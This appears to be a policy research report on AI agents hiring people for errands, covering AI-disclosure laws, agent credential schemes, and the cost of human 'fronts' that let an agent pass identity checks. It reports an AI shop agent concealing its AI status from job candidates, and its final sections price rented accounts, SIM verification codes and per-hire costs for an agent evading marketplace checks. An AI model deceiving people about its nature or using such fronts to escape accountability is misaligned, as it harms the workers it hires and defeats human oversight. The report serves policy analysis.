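
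The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business to disclose that a customer is talking to generative AI only if the customer clearly and unambiguously asks. The Taskrabbit worker's half-joking question about robots might not have been clear enough. A business whose AI identifies itself at the start and throughout the conversation is safe from enforcement. Other businesses risk fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

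Utah's duty probably does not cover the errand. It applies to a supplier in a consumer transaction, which in Utah's consumer law mainly means providing goods or services to someone for personal or household use. Here the courier provides the service and the agent's principal receives it. The duty may also be temporary, because Utah's AI policy act is due to expire in July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

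Maine's law is broader in one respect, because it applies even if nobody asks whether the chatbot is an AI or intends to deceive. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human, unless the consumer is clearly notified that it is not. But it has the same gap as Utah's law, since a courier selling labour is not normally a consumer. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice, with penalties of up to $1,000 according to CompliancePoint's *Maine’s New AI Transparency Law*.

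| Law | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Does the $25 errand count? | What removes the duty or liability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The agent's provider | Direct interaction with a human | Yes | An obvious AI; authorised crime investigation | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| California | The person using the bot | Intent to mislead, plus knowing deception about the content | Probably, but only if the offer itself is deceptive | Clear disclosure | None in the bot law |
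| Utah | The business using the AI | A clear question from a customer | Probably not | Disclosure at the start and throughout | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | The person using the chatbot | A reasonable consumer may be misled | Probably not | Clear notice | Up to $1,000 |

### Whose intent counts when the agent decides to hide?

Of these four laws, only California's depends on intent to mislead. Only a "person" can break it, meaning a human, a company or another legal entity. The agent's own reasons for hiding that it is an AI are therefore legally irrelevant, even if it wrote them down.

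If the principal orders the agent to pose as a human, the principal has the necessary intent. But if the principal asks only for the parcel, and the agent poses as a human because it works out that couriers reply more often to people, the courier is just as deceived although no person intended it. Under the old rules on human agents, an employer can be responsible for what an employee says on the job. A court might extend those rules to software, but it is unclear whether they apply.

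Luna disclosed that it was an AI when job candidates asked directly but "didn't always lead with it", according to Andon Labs' website, as quoted in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). But Saporiti's *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* reports that Luna never opened with it. Some candidates found out only after asking it to turn on its camera. Luna treated suppliers the same way. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a short summary of the company's own account, Luna kept quiet when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring.

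California's law probably did not apply to those interviews, because the jobs and the pay were real. But the founders told Good Morning America that they had watched the hiring process without intervening, which suggests how a user might form an intent to mislead after an agent has started work. If a user sees the agent passing as human and chooses to leave it running, whether that choice amounts to intent would depend on what the user knew and whether they could have stopped it.

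The other laws avoid the problem in different ways. Maine's law depends on the effect on a reasonable consumer, and the EU's depends on how the provider designed the system. Utah bars businesses from arguing in their defense that the AI made the statement or committed the act. That rule would fit well if an AI hired someone without approval, but it applies only to the laws that Utah's consumer protection division enforces.

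### Do workers turn down an AI client?

No published experiment seems to have measured how many people refuse, ask for more money or report the offer when a client that is openly an AI offers them paid work. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by posting the same errand many times, labeling half the posts as coming from an AI, and comparing the applications. The closest experiments tested AI as a manager or judge of work that people had already agreed to do.

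In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people worked on making an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, in three rounds of ten minutes. After each round, a manager rated them and paid them 0, 20 or 50 cents. Human managers paid 29 cents on average. An AI manager that followed human-written rules paid 18 cents, about 40 percent less, but its workers did not rate their treatment as less fair. A second, harsher AI manager paid 11 cents, and its workers felt less fairly treated and were less motivated.

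The finding that workers stayed motivated under the first AI is less secure than the paper's title suggests. Dong and colleagues estimated a drop of 0.07 on their scale for that group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05. The estimated drop under the harsher AI was 0.14, which falls within that interval, so the experiment cannot rule out an equally large loss of motivation under both. The participants were also mostly young men playing a game they knew, and they could not bargain or organise.

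In a second experiment, knowing about the AI changed how people worked. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 American online workers to write captions for 20 images. They told about half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. Those with the AI grader wrote more, averaging 251 characters against 229, but spent less time on each caption. At a given length, their captions were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower in quality, whether humans or AI measured it. They also apparently used outside tools, judging mainly by pasted text, for about 20 percent of captions, against about 10 percent in the other group.

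If this carries over to errands, a courier who knows that software will check the delivery might take less care, or skip the job and send a photograph that satisfies the software. Even an honest client would then have a reason to hide that it is using an AI agent. But running an errand is very different from writing a caption, and human researchers offered the money in both experiments.

Evidence from real marketplaces suggests that many workers would accept work from an AI. RentAHuman, which promises AI clients, has attracted far more workers than it has jobs, though people who choose such a site are probably more willing than the average courier. Luna's two employees also took their jobs, but the news reports do not establish how many candidates declined because of the AI.

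### What disclosure can add

The argument from consent does not depend on many workers refusing. A courier may want to know who will be responsible if the pay does not arrive or the parcel turns out to be stolen. Learning only that the client is an AI does little to settle that. The EU's requirement to name the person behind the agent is more useful, because the courier could look up the name or give it to the police. However, the disclosure rule does not require anyone to check that the name is correct.

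Workers are also often the only people who see both the client's messages and the place where the task happens. A courier who knows that the client is software may be more likely to ask questions or report the job after noticing an odd detail, such as a stranger's name on the parcel. One report would reveal little about a plan divided among many workers, but several might let a marketplace connect the errands.

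Disclosure could also help a later investigation. If the agent said in the chat that it was an AI, the police would know to look for its operator and logs. If it denied being an AI, the denial might itself be a breach, and might be easier to prove than the plan behind the errand.

These laws depend on the agent disclosing itself, because they give the courier no way to detect an AI that doesn't. The European Commission acknowledges that people find it increasingly hard to tell whether they are dealing with a human. A company with a brand and a European office has good reason to comply, but someone using an agent to steal parcels already risks a heavier penalty than a fine for a missing label. Labels can also be wrong, as when RentAHuman marked tasks submitted by software as "human".

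Partial compliance could even make workers less careful. If most honest agents identify themselves, a courier may assume that an unlabelled message comes from a person. And if agents become common clients, couriers may see the label so often that they stop reading it. The Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and recommends matching disclosures to the context.

It also suggests that agents should give verifiable proof of their AI identity where feasible. If the agent said who was behind the offer, a courier could then check that claim.

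## Can agent credentials tie an AI to a responsible person?

An *agent credential* is a digitally signed statement of which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits. It can tie an AI agent to a responsible person if that person wants the link and the receiving site checks the credential. But the schemes companies have built so far are voluntary, so an agent can omit its credential and use an ordinary account, as a person would.

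### The $25 errand with a credential

Credentials rely on digital signatures. The agent signs a message with its private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, based their design on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Combined with signed requests, the design would handle the parcel errand roughly like this:

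1. The principal logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues an *ID token* with information about her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which can describe the software and its limitations.
3. She signs a *delegation token*. It might allow the agent to hire one courier on one marketplace, for at most $25, before six o'clock. It also refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent.
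4. The agent sends the booking to the marketplace with these tokens and signs the request with its own key.
5. The marketplace checks the signatures, the expiry time and whether the principal has revoked the permission. It then compares the booking with the limits.
6. If everything matches, the marketplace accepts the booking and records on whose authority the agent acted.

If a principal shares her password with an agent, the marketplace sees only her account. If she gives the agent a delegation token instead, the marketplace can see that an agent is acting, and she can cancel the agent's permission without changing her password. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, cryptography can prevent the second agent from getting more permission than the first has, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). For example, an agent with a $25 limit could give the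 second agent a $10 limit but not a $50 one.

The limits work only if a computer can check them. South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on limits on resources, such as which sites an agent may use, rather than limits on tasks, because ordinary software can enforce resource limits. Task limits usually have to be written in plain language, which an AI model may misread or an attacker may manipulate.

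The marketplace can easily check the errand's price and deadline, but it cannot check whether a booking follows an instruction to collect only the principal's own parcels, because it does not know who owns the parcel. If the agent booked the collection of somebody else's parcel for $25, the booking would pass every step above.

A long series of errands is easier to stop. The system in *Provable Authority* (2026) checks each request against a per-transaction limit and a total limit, and reserves the amount before letting the agent proceed. With a total limit of $100, the fifth $25 errand would fail. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of the session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. That might catch a crime divided into harmless-looking errands, but only if someone had already forbidden that combination.

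### What the research proposals prove

The identity at the start of the chain can be weak. South and colleagues would accept a link to either an email account or a more robust digital identity. If nobody has verified who owns the email account, the delegation token proves only that the account's user authorised the agent.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, rather than for its user. An instance is roughly one user's chat session, and two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one. The ID would combine identifiers for the system and the instance, and could link to safety documentation, past incidents and the IDs of any agents that the instance created or that created it.

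In one scenario, a user's agent launches several other agents, run by different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each calling agent's ID. The police follow the links from those IDs back to the original agent, and the company that runs it can look up the user.

Someone could defeat an agent ID system by altering an ID on its way to the site, forging one in an AI company's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues would use encrypted connections to guard against alteration, digital signatures to guard against forgery, and a cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's output to guard against use by a different agent. The site must also trust the company that created the ID, but they leave that issue aside.

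The basic ID that Chan and colleagues propose does not contain the user's name, so it can be traced to a person only through the AI company's records. If someone runs an agent on their own computer, no AI company has those records. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that would issue IDs to these users, modelled on one that issues security certificates to websites. The IDs would let their agents meet a site's requirements, but an automated certificate would not by itself establish who the users are.

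*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a tax authority, gives each person at most one credential after a check that involves something offline, such as a passport or a visit. The holder then proves to a site that they have a credential with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved. Each site sees a different pseudonym, and the sites and the issuer could not link a person's pseudonyms even if they worked together.

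A marketplace could then limit each person to one account, so a suspended client could not come back under a new name. The holder could also attach the credential to an AI agent to show that a real person stands behind it. But Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the credential alone does not identify that person to someone who wants to sue.

| Proposal | What a valid credential proves | What it does not prove |
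|---|---|---|
| AI system ID (Chan and colleagues) | Which instance is acting, and usually which company runs it | Who the user is, or whether the user approved the task |
| Delegation token (South and colleagues) | That the user of a particular account authorised this agent within stated limits | That anyone verified the user's identity, or that the task is honest |
| Personhood credential (Adler and colleagues) | That an issuer gave the credential to a real person | Who that person is, or whether software is now using the credential |

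None of these credentials proves that an agent is still following its principal, because a hijacked agent keeps its keys.

A delegation token could still help settle who is responsible afterwards. Under the law of agency, a principal can be bound by what a delegate only appears to have authority to do. South and colleagues point out that a signed token would let the other side confirm the delegate's actual authority before making a deal. The token could also protect the principal. If she had authorised the agent to buy only office supplies and it hired a courier, she would have a signed record that it exceeded its limits, which she would lack if she had just given it her card.

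### What the card networks and Google have built

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay let online shops recognise approved AI agents. Developers register their agents with a card network, which lists the agents' public keys in a directory. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic and blocks bots for many websites, checks each request on a shop's behalf, according to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*.

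Cloudflare looks up the agent's key, confirms that the signature is valid and has not expired, and checks a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. It also rejects any request whose one-time code it has recently seen, so nobody can copy an old request and resend it. The signature in Cloudflare's example is valid for one hour.

Visa's protocol lets a shop verify that a registered agent sent a request. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent also sends data on whether its user already has an account with the shop, and can include payment details. If Taskrabbit adopted the protocol, it would take the shop's role, and the courier would learn about the agent only if Taskrabbit passed the information on.

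Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to prove what the user agreed to. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two signed statements called *mandates*, one covering the purchase, which goes to the seller, and one covering the payment, which goes to the companies that handle the money. If the user is present, she approves the final order on a screen that ordinary software controls, because an AI model might misrepresent what she is signing.

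If she will be away, she signs *open* mandates, which list conditions and name the agent's public key. They might allow one delivery from either of two named marketplaces, for up to $25. Once the agent finds an order that fits, it signs *closed* mandates for that order with its own key. The seller and the payment companies must each verify that the order meets the conditions. A seller unsure what the user wants can also require her to come back and confirm.

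Two features of AP2 weaken this proof. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a "trusted agent provider" model, in which the company that supplies the agent signs in place of the user. The seller then has the company's assurance that the user consented, but not her own signature. AP2 also forbids an agent to use the same open mandate for several orders, but it relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. A misbehaving agent could try to spend one $25 permission at both marketplaces. *Provable Authority* cites later work that adds enforcement so that each permission works only once.

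The conditions are also designed for shopping. AP2 can require an order to contain a particular pair of shoes because each product has an ID. An hour of delivery work could have an ID too, but that ID would be the same whoever owned the parcel. Developers can add new types of conditions, but the marketplace would still need a reliable way to check them.

### Human-backed agents, public registries and standards

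World, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman, offers a credential called World ID as proof that its holder is human. In 2026 it released a trial version of AgentKit, which lets people delegate their World ID to AI agents. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol for software. A website that receives an x402 payment could therefore ask for proof that a human is behind the payment, though the proof would not include the person's name.

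The ERC-8004 standard instead creates three public registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain. One records who an agent is, another what its clients think of it, and the third whether anyone independent has checked its work (Singh, 2026). Authors from Google, Coinbase, the Ethereum Foundation and the wallet company MetaMask proposed the standard in August 2025.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* describes each entry in the identity registry as a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could presumably acquire the agent's good reputation too. The entry leads to a blockchain address, which software can create for itself. Registration makes an agent recognisable across jobs but does not require any person to take responsibility for it. RNWY's *ERC-8004*, from a company that sells a rival form of agent identity, reports more than 24,000 registrations in the first week on Ethereum's main network.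 This figure does not show how many of these agents function or have known owners.

Standards bodies are trying to make these schemes compatible. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, announced in April that it would base specifications for agents on AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related Mastercard design. Members from Google, OpenAI and the pharmacy company CVS Health chair its group on agent authentication, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair its group on payments. These companies can get a standard widely adopted quickly, but they mostly want agents to be able to buy things, and protecting the people agents hire is not an obvious priority for them.

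NIST, whose identity guidelines cover only human beings, has started more slowly. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on how current login and authorisation standards might extend to software agents. Adler and colleagues also want NIST to re-examine its guidelines for people, because AI-generated video can now imitate a live applicant. An impostor who passed the identity check could then sign valid delegations.

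### The "know your agent" pilots

Payment companies have begun to use the phrase "know your agent" for checks on which agent is paying, who owns it and who authorised it. In September 2026, Ant International announced that it was working with Visa and Mastercard on a way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise one another's trusted agents (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*). The three companies are working through a platform that Singapore's central bank convened.

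*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots. In the first, Visa and the business payment companies BILL and Billtrust let agents pay invoices that a buyer has already approved. Billtrust authenticates the agent through Visa's protocol, and BILL completes the payment.

In the second test, an agent for the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed euros in an account at Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business. The agent could request currency trades under a signed mandate. An agent on the Kinexys side compared each request with the mandate and could make the trade, refuse it or refer it to a human. The test involved one agent on each side, and the companies already knew each other.

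Hiring a courier is much harder to fit into such a system, because the agent has to choose a stranger, agree on terms and pay. Daly concludes that the pilots are far from letting agents do this independently. Yet Andon Labs' agent Luna had already hired painters with an ordinary company card. Because agents can hire people without credentials, the pilots' slow progress does little to stop them.

Adoption is hard to measure but seems low. In July 2026, *AP2*, by the website-testing company Lumar, rated use of Google's protocol as "early pilots" with a flat trend. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that it was too early to know whether agent identity systems would work at scale. A year later, the published pilots are still too narrow to answer that question.

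### What if an agent leaves its credential out?

Companies have some reason to register their agents. Many sites block automated traffic, and Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let through agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. Registration helps a legitimate shopping agent gain customers, but it offers much less to an agent that can already pass as a person, and that agent's maker may prefer to stay hidden. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that, other things being equal, creators of AIs prefer their systems' actions to be hard to trace to them.

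Adler and colleagues give a reason voluntary credentials might work anyway. If agents with trustworthy principals show their credentials, others will start to suspect the agents that don't. The most respectable of the remaining principals then have a reason to have their agents show credentials too, and this repeats until the absence of credentials is itself a warning sign. Economists call this *unraveling*.

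The argument assumes that everyone knows which clients are agents. Suppose a marketplace's clients are 950 people and 50 agents, and 40 of the agents show a credential. Of the 960 clients without one, only ten, about 1 percent, are agents. The marketplace learns almost nothing from a missing credential, because people don't have agent credentials either.

A missing ID is more informative on a channel meant only for agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a service with a separate channel for agents can require IDs there, while one that also deals with other users may find this harder. Upwork's official connection is such a channel, and RentAHuman could require a credential on its connector for agents. But an agent could avoid that rule by using RentAHuman's ordinary website.

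### Refusing all undeclared software

A marketplace could close this gap by banning automated clients that lack a credential, but to enforce the ban on its ordinary website, it would have to tell software from people. Chan and colleagues suggest using tests similar to CAPTCHAs and requiring an ID from anyone who fails. They admit that AI may learn to pass such tests, and Adler and colleagues already consider CAPTCHAs inadequate against capable AI.

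Sites can also look at behaviour. Lev Brodsky, the chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, without the usual signs of a human using the site, looks suspicious to fraud systems. An agent could avoid the first two signals by working in the daytime on its principal's computer. A strict filter would also catch harmless automation, such as a small firm's script that posts the same job every week. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* expresses doubt that ID requirements could extend to all software, because ordinary programs do not have IDs.

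Even an imperfect ban on undeclared agents would let a marketplace treat any undeclared software it detected as a more serious sign of trouble, once honest agents had an approved way in. Makers of commercial agents would probably comply because they have a business to lose, which would leave fewer automated accounts to investigate. An agent with no principal would have to imitate a person, find someone to vouch for it or go to a marketplace without the ban.

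The marketplace could instead make every client prove that they are human or show a credential for their agent, so that it no longer needs to recognise software when an account opens. But a client could prove that she is human, open the account and hand it to an undeclared agent. Adler and colleagues recognise this problem with dating apps that want to forbid AI-written conversations. They suggest looking for signs of AI, such as an account active at all hours, but the site would then have to tell software from people again.

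A fresh proof of personhood for each hire would be stronger because the person would have to take part again, as they do when a bank authenticates a purchase. The benefit disappears if the agent can also operate the phone that holds the credential, or if the person approves every request without reading it. South and colleagues warn about such unread approvals, which they call "prompt fatigue".

### The price in privacy

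The designers raise many of the objections to their own schemes. South and colleagues note that the identity provider takes part in every login with their tokens, so it could build a record of which services a person's agents use. They propose giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user and sharing fewer logs. The agent could instead carry *verifiable credentials*, which it can show without consulting the provider each time and which reveal only the facts a service needs. Developers would have to do more work to make these as easy to renew and revoke as the tokens.

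Chan and colleagues worry that companies could track an agent's ID from site to site, as they track people's browsers with cookies. An assistant that runs for years could reveal a lot about its user. Governments might also force AI companies to name the users behind particular agents. Chan and colleagues therefore want to limit any ID requirement to situations where an agent could have a large effect, such as making big payments or contacting people. They mention crowdwork platforms, so the $25 errand might qualify despite its low price. They would also let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. This protects privacy but also allows agents to remain anonymous.

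Personhood credentials protect privacy better but could exclude people. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. People might also speak less freely if they doubted the promise of anonymity. Some governments have restricted data collection by Worldcoin, now called World, though some later lifted the restrictions. Adler and colleagues recommend several competing issuers, independent audits and storing as little data as possible. They add that sites can make the credential optional for basic services.

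Privacy also makes it harder to find the person responsible. If the courier's pay never arrives, a personhood credential lets the marketplace suspend the client but does not reveal whom the courier could sue. One compromise is to show the marketplace a pseudonym and let the authorities obtain the name from whoever issued the credential. Chan and colleagues consider this kind of selective disclosure. Such disclosure requires somebody to keep a database of names, which thieves could steal and governments could misuse.

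### Lent credentials

Any of these credentials can end up with someone who shouldn't have it. Chan and colleagues compare this to adults buying alcohol for minors, because a person with a valid ID can pass on either the ID or what they obtain with it. They expect some users to refuse to do either, since a borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. That risk would matter much more to a company with years of good reviews than to someone who opened an account last week and doesn't plan to use it again.

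Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people prove that they are human and then hand their accounts to bots. They propose regular checks that the original holder still has the credential, and a limit on the number of accounts per credential. Such a limit works well against someone who needs thousands of fake accounts to spread propaganda, but an agent that hires people may need only one account to book 40 couriers. To restrain it, the marketplace would have to limit hires per person, which would also affect honest businesses.

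Lending an identity is riskier with a signed delegation than with a shared password. If the lender signed a token that allowed an agent to hire couriers, the police would have her written consent and might have her name. But the token would not prove that she chose the errands or knew what the agent was for. Someone who was paid a few dollars to sign, or who thought she was signing up for a shopping assistant, would produce a signature as valid as one from the agent's real principal.

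## How cheaply can a human front defeat the checks?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best AI systems of summer 2025, working without human help, succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on tasks related to copying themselves across the internet. The tests were simplified, though, and the institute thought real-world success unlikely. An agent with a human front needs these abilities less, because a real person passes the identity check and hands over the account. Court records and price studies suggest that a front costs between tens and hundreds of dollars. If the account lasts for dozens of hires, that adds only a few dollars to each one. But the agent also takes a risk, because the front knows about the account and could tell others.

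### Didenko's 871 identities

Oleksandr Didenko, from Kyiv, ran a website that rented out accounts on freelance marketplaces and at money transmitters. His customers were remote IT workers who wanted to be hired under other people's names, and some were North Koreans working in breach of sanctions. The FBI agent David Booth sets out the evidence in *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant* (2024), including a spreadsheet of about 871 identities in Didenko's email and payments connected with the scheme going back to January 2018.

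Some of the 871 had lent their names knowingly, while others were victims of identity theft. Didenko also paid people in the United States to look after the computers that employers sent to his customers. He made 16 payments to one such person in Virginia in 2023, averaging about $127. Didenko's own payment accounts took in about $920,000 in less than six years, or roughly $1,050 for each identity, though some of that money was then passed on to other people.

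The service was also quick. One customer asked for a freelancer account on May 31, 2023, and had the login the next day.

The FBI built its case mainly on court-authorised searches of Didenko's email and chats. The authorities seized the website in May 2024, and Poland extradited Didenko that December. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. He also agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. His customers had got jobs at 40 US companies. According to The Record, the department said North Korea's scheme would be much harder to run without suppliers like him.

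### Chapman's laptops and bank accounts

Christina Chapman did similar work from her home in Arizona. She looked after employers' laptops for North Korean IT workers, who used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at 309 US companies. The scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, according to AZPM, and brought in more than $17 million.

Chapman was also a *money mule*, a person who passes other people's money through their own account. Companies paid the workers' wages into her bank accounts and she sent the money abroad, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Didenko's records contain similar transfers. In April 2021, one of his accounts received $1,425 and sent out $1,425 on the same day.

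The FBI searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and found more than 90 computers, with notes naming the company and identity that went with each. Three of those identities had also appeared in a US cybersecurity firm's investigation of its own former contractors. That investigation began with a tip that someone using an internet address linked to North Korean spies had updated a former contractor's LinkedIn page. A judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison in July 2025.

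The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a similar operation that used at least 80 stolen identities to get work at more than 100 companies.

### Rented rider accounts in Britain

Food couriers in Britain lend accounts on a smaller scale, often to people they know. In 2019 Mendonça, Kougiannou and Clark interviewed 31 couriers at one delivery company in a city in the English Midlands. Five were migrants without permission to work, who used accounts belonging to relatives, acquaintances or strangers they had found on social media. Six others had rented out their own legitimate accounts.

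Some people lend out accounts as a business. A reporter posing as a migrant found a man with at least nine accounts, eight of which he had already lent out, according to AOL's *Why your takeaway delivery rider could be an illegal Channel migrant*. Lenders have also advertised openly in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found Facebook groups for trading driver accounts, including one called "Doordash & Uber Account For Rent And Sell Group".

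One in four gig workers has rented or sold access to an account, according to a survey by the credit bureau TransUnion, summarised in Biometric Update's *ID renting big problem for gig economy*. TransUnion sells identity checks, so it has an interest in a high figure. Even if the true share were one in twenty, an AI agent looking for a front would have many people to ask.

Nobody seems to have measured how long a rented rider account lasts. A manager told Mendonça and colleagues that the company caught borrowers through riders' selfies and reports from restaurants, customers and other couriers, but couriers said few people cared. Companies have since tightened their checks under government pressure. *Irregularised migrant workers in the UK food delivery sector* (2025), based on interviews with 12 riders and 12 others involved in the sector, finds that daily biometric checks and limits on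 sharing accounts greatly reduced opportunities to borrow them. The Home Office said in June 2025 that companies had acted against thousands of accounts. In July, when it announced a data-sharing agreement with the companies, it acknowledged that abuse continued.

The tighter checks also changed who benefits from account lending. Many migrants left the work or accepted more exploitative arrangements, according to the University of Birmingham's *Research exposes structural exploitation of migrant workers*. This suggests that frequent checks make fronts scarcer and more expensive, but that some people still pay for them. Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026) reports that British right-to-work rules have since been extended to companies that use individual subcontractors, and Croft's *Right to Work changes in new Home Office draft, coming 1 October*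 (2026) gives October as the starting date. The rules require checks on the rider, not on the person who orders the delivery.

### What accounts and checks sell for

Defeating a phone check costs far less than defeating a document check, and it doesn't require a front. Vendors with large stocks of SIM cards sell the codes that websites text to confirm new accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these vendors' prices for more than 500 platforms. Verified Upwork accounts are at the expensive end, and Comparitech looked at sellers' asking prices for them in 2019. British press reports, including Kennedy's *Food delivery firms to tighten measures to stop 'illicit account-sharing'*, give rents for rider accounts.

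| What the buyer gets | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A phone check for one account | $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK | Cambridge index, average for the year to July 2025 |
| A freelancer account, rented | $80 upfront and $80 a month | Didenko's chats, 2023 |
| An account at a money transmitter | $250 | Didenko's chats, 2023 |
| A US home for an employer's computer | $200 upfront and $200 a month | Didenko's chats, 2023 |
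| A food-delivery account, rented | £40 to £70 a week | Kennedy; AOL |
| A verified Upwork account, bought outright | More than $1,300 on average | Comparitech, asking prices in 2019 |

Paying the Cambridge prices does not guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 percent of the time with another. Even at the lower rate, a buyer who paid the average US price for every attempt would spend an average of $1.24 per verified account.

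A phone check cost $4.93 in Japan, 19 times the American price, and $3.24 in Australia. The university attributes these prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. But even $4.93 is only a fifth of the price of the parcel errand, and the buyer pays it once per account. A marketplace that asks a new client only for a phone number therefore sets a very low barrier.

The gap between $80 to rent a freelancer account and $1,300 to buy one is probably there partly because buyers keep the account and any reputation it has earned, and partly because sellers do not always get their asking price. Neither figure is a good guide to the price of a client account, because a client needs no work history to hire someone.

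### What carries over from workers to clients

All these fronts helped people who were posing as workers. No public case seems to involve an AI agent that recruited a front on its own. There is also no comparable price for a rented client account, and marketplaces check clients so lightly that most people have no reason to rent one.

Someone fronting for a client would have less to do than someone fronting for a worker. Chapman looked after computers for about three years, and a British rider may have to show their face every day, but someone who opens a Taskrabbit client account and adds a card may never hear from the company again. If a marketplace checked the client's face repeatedly, the front would have to be available each time and would probably want more money. Didenko told one customer that a front who could handle video interviews would charge for each one.

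Someone who borrows a worker's account can pay the rent out of its earnings, but a client's account only spends money, so someone has to fund it first. The front might keep any money the agent puts in. If the front's own card pays, the front might be left with the bill and would be foolish to agree without a deposit. Didenko offered something close to a client account when he rented out payment cards. Customers sent him money, which he loaded onto a card after taking a fee, so they had to trust him with the balance.

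This difference also makes a client's front harder to detect, because a bank is more likely to notice wages passing through an account than small purchases from a marketplace.

The human customers in these cases could find a supplier, bargain and complain about bad service. An agent would have to do the same. That no longer seems far-fetched, because Andon Labs' agent Luna has found and briefed tradespeople by phone. Didenko also accepted stablecoins, so customers did not need a bank account to pay him.

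### The cost per hire

Suppose an agent pays a front *F* dollars for an account. When the marketplace or bank eventually closes it, the agent loses whatever balance is left, *L*. If the agent makes *N* hires before that happens, the front adds this much to the cost of each one:

(*F* + *L*) / *N*

One RentAHuman task offered $150 for a verified account at a financial platform. If *F* is $150, *L* is $100 and *N* is 50, the added cost is ($150 + $100) / 50, or $5 per hire. These inputs are assumptions, and *N* matters most because it could vary so widely.

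| Hires before the account closes | Added cost per hire | Total cost of a $25 errand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 | $275 |
| 5 | $50 | $75 |
| 10 | $25 | $50 |
| 50 | $5 | $30 |
| 200 | $1.25 | $26.25 |

Using a human front makes an errand eleven times as expensive if the account closes after one hire. Spread over fifty hires, the front adds less to the price of each errand than many people would tip.

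The Didenko affidavit gives a rough idea of how long an account might last. In 2023, one customer ordered three payment accounts in the same stolen name, paying $250 each for at least the first two. The customer ordered the second account 83 days after receiving the first, and the third 52 days after receiving the second. If each order replaced an account that had closed, and an agent made one hire a day and lost a $100 balance at closure, the added cost per hire would be $4.22 for an account that lasted 83 days and $6.73 for one that lasted 52. However, the customer may have wanted several accounts at once. In that case, the earlier accounts lasted longer and the cost per hire was lower.

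At Didenko's price for a freelancer account, an agent would pay $80 upfront and $80 a month in rent. If it made 20 hires a month and lost $100 when the account was closed after three months, it would spend $420 on 60 hires, or $7 each. If the account lasted a full year, the cost would fall to $4.75 per hire. At that rate of hiring, it could never fall below $4, because the rent alone comes to $4 per hire.

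Fronts can also cheat the agent. If half of them took the $150 and disappeared, the agent would pay an average of $300 for each working account, and the added cost per hire, spread over 50 hires, would rise from $5 to $8. An agent with a budget could absorb the loss, but one that had saved just enough for a single attempt could be left unable to try again.

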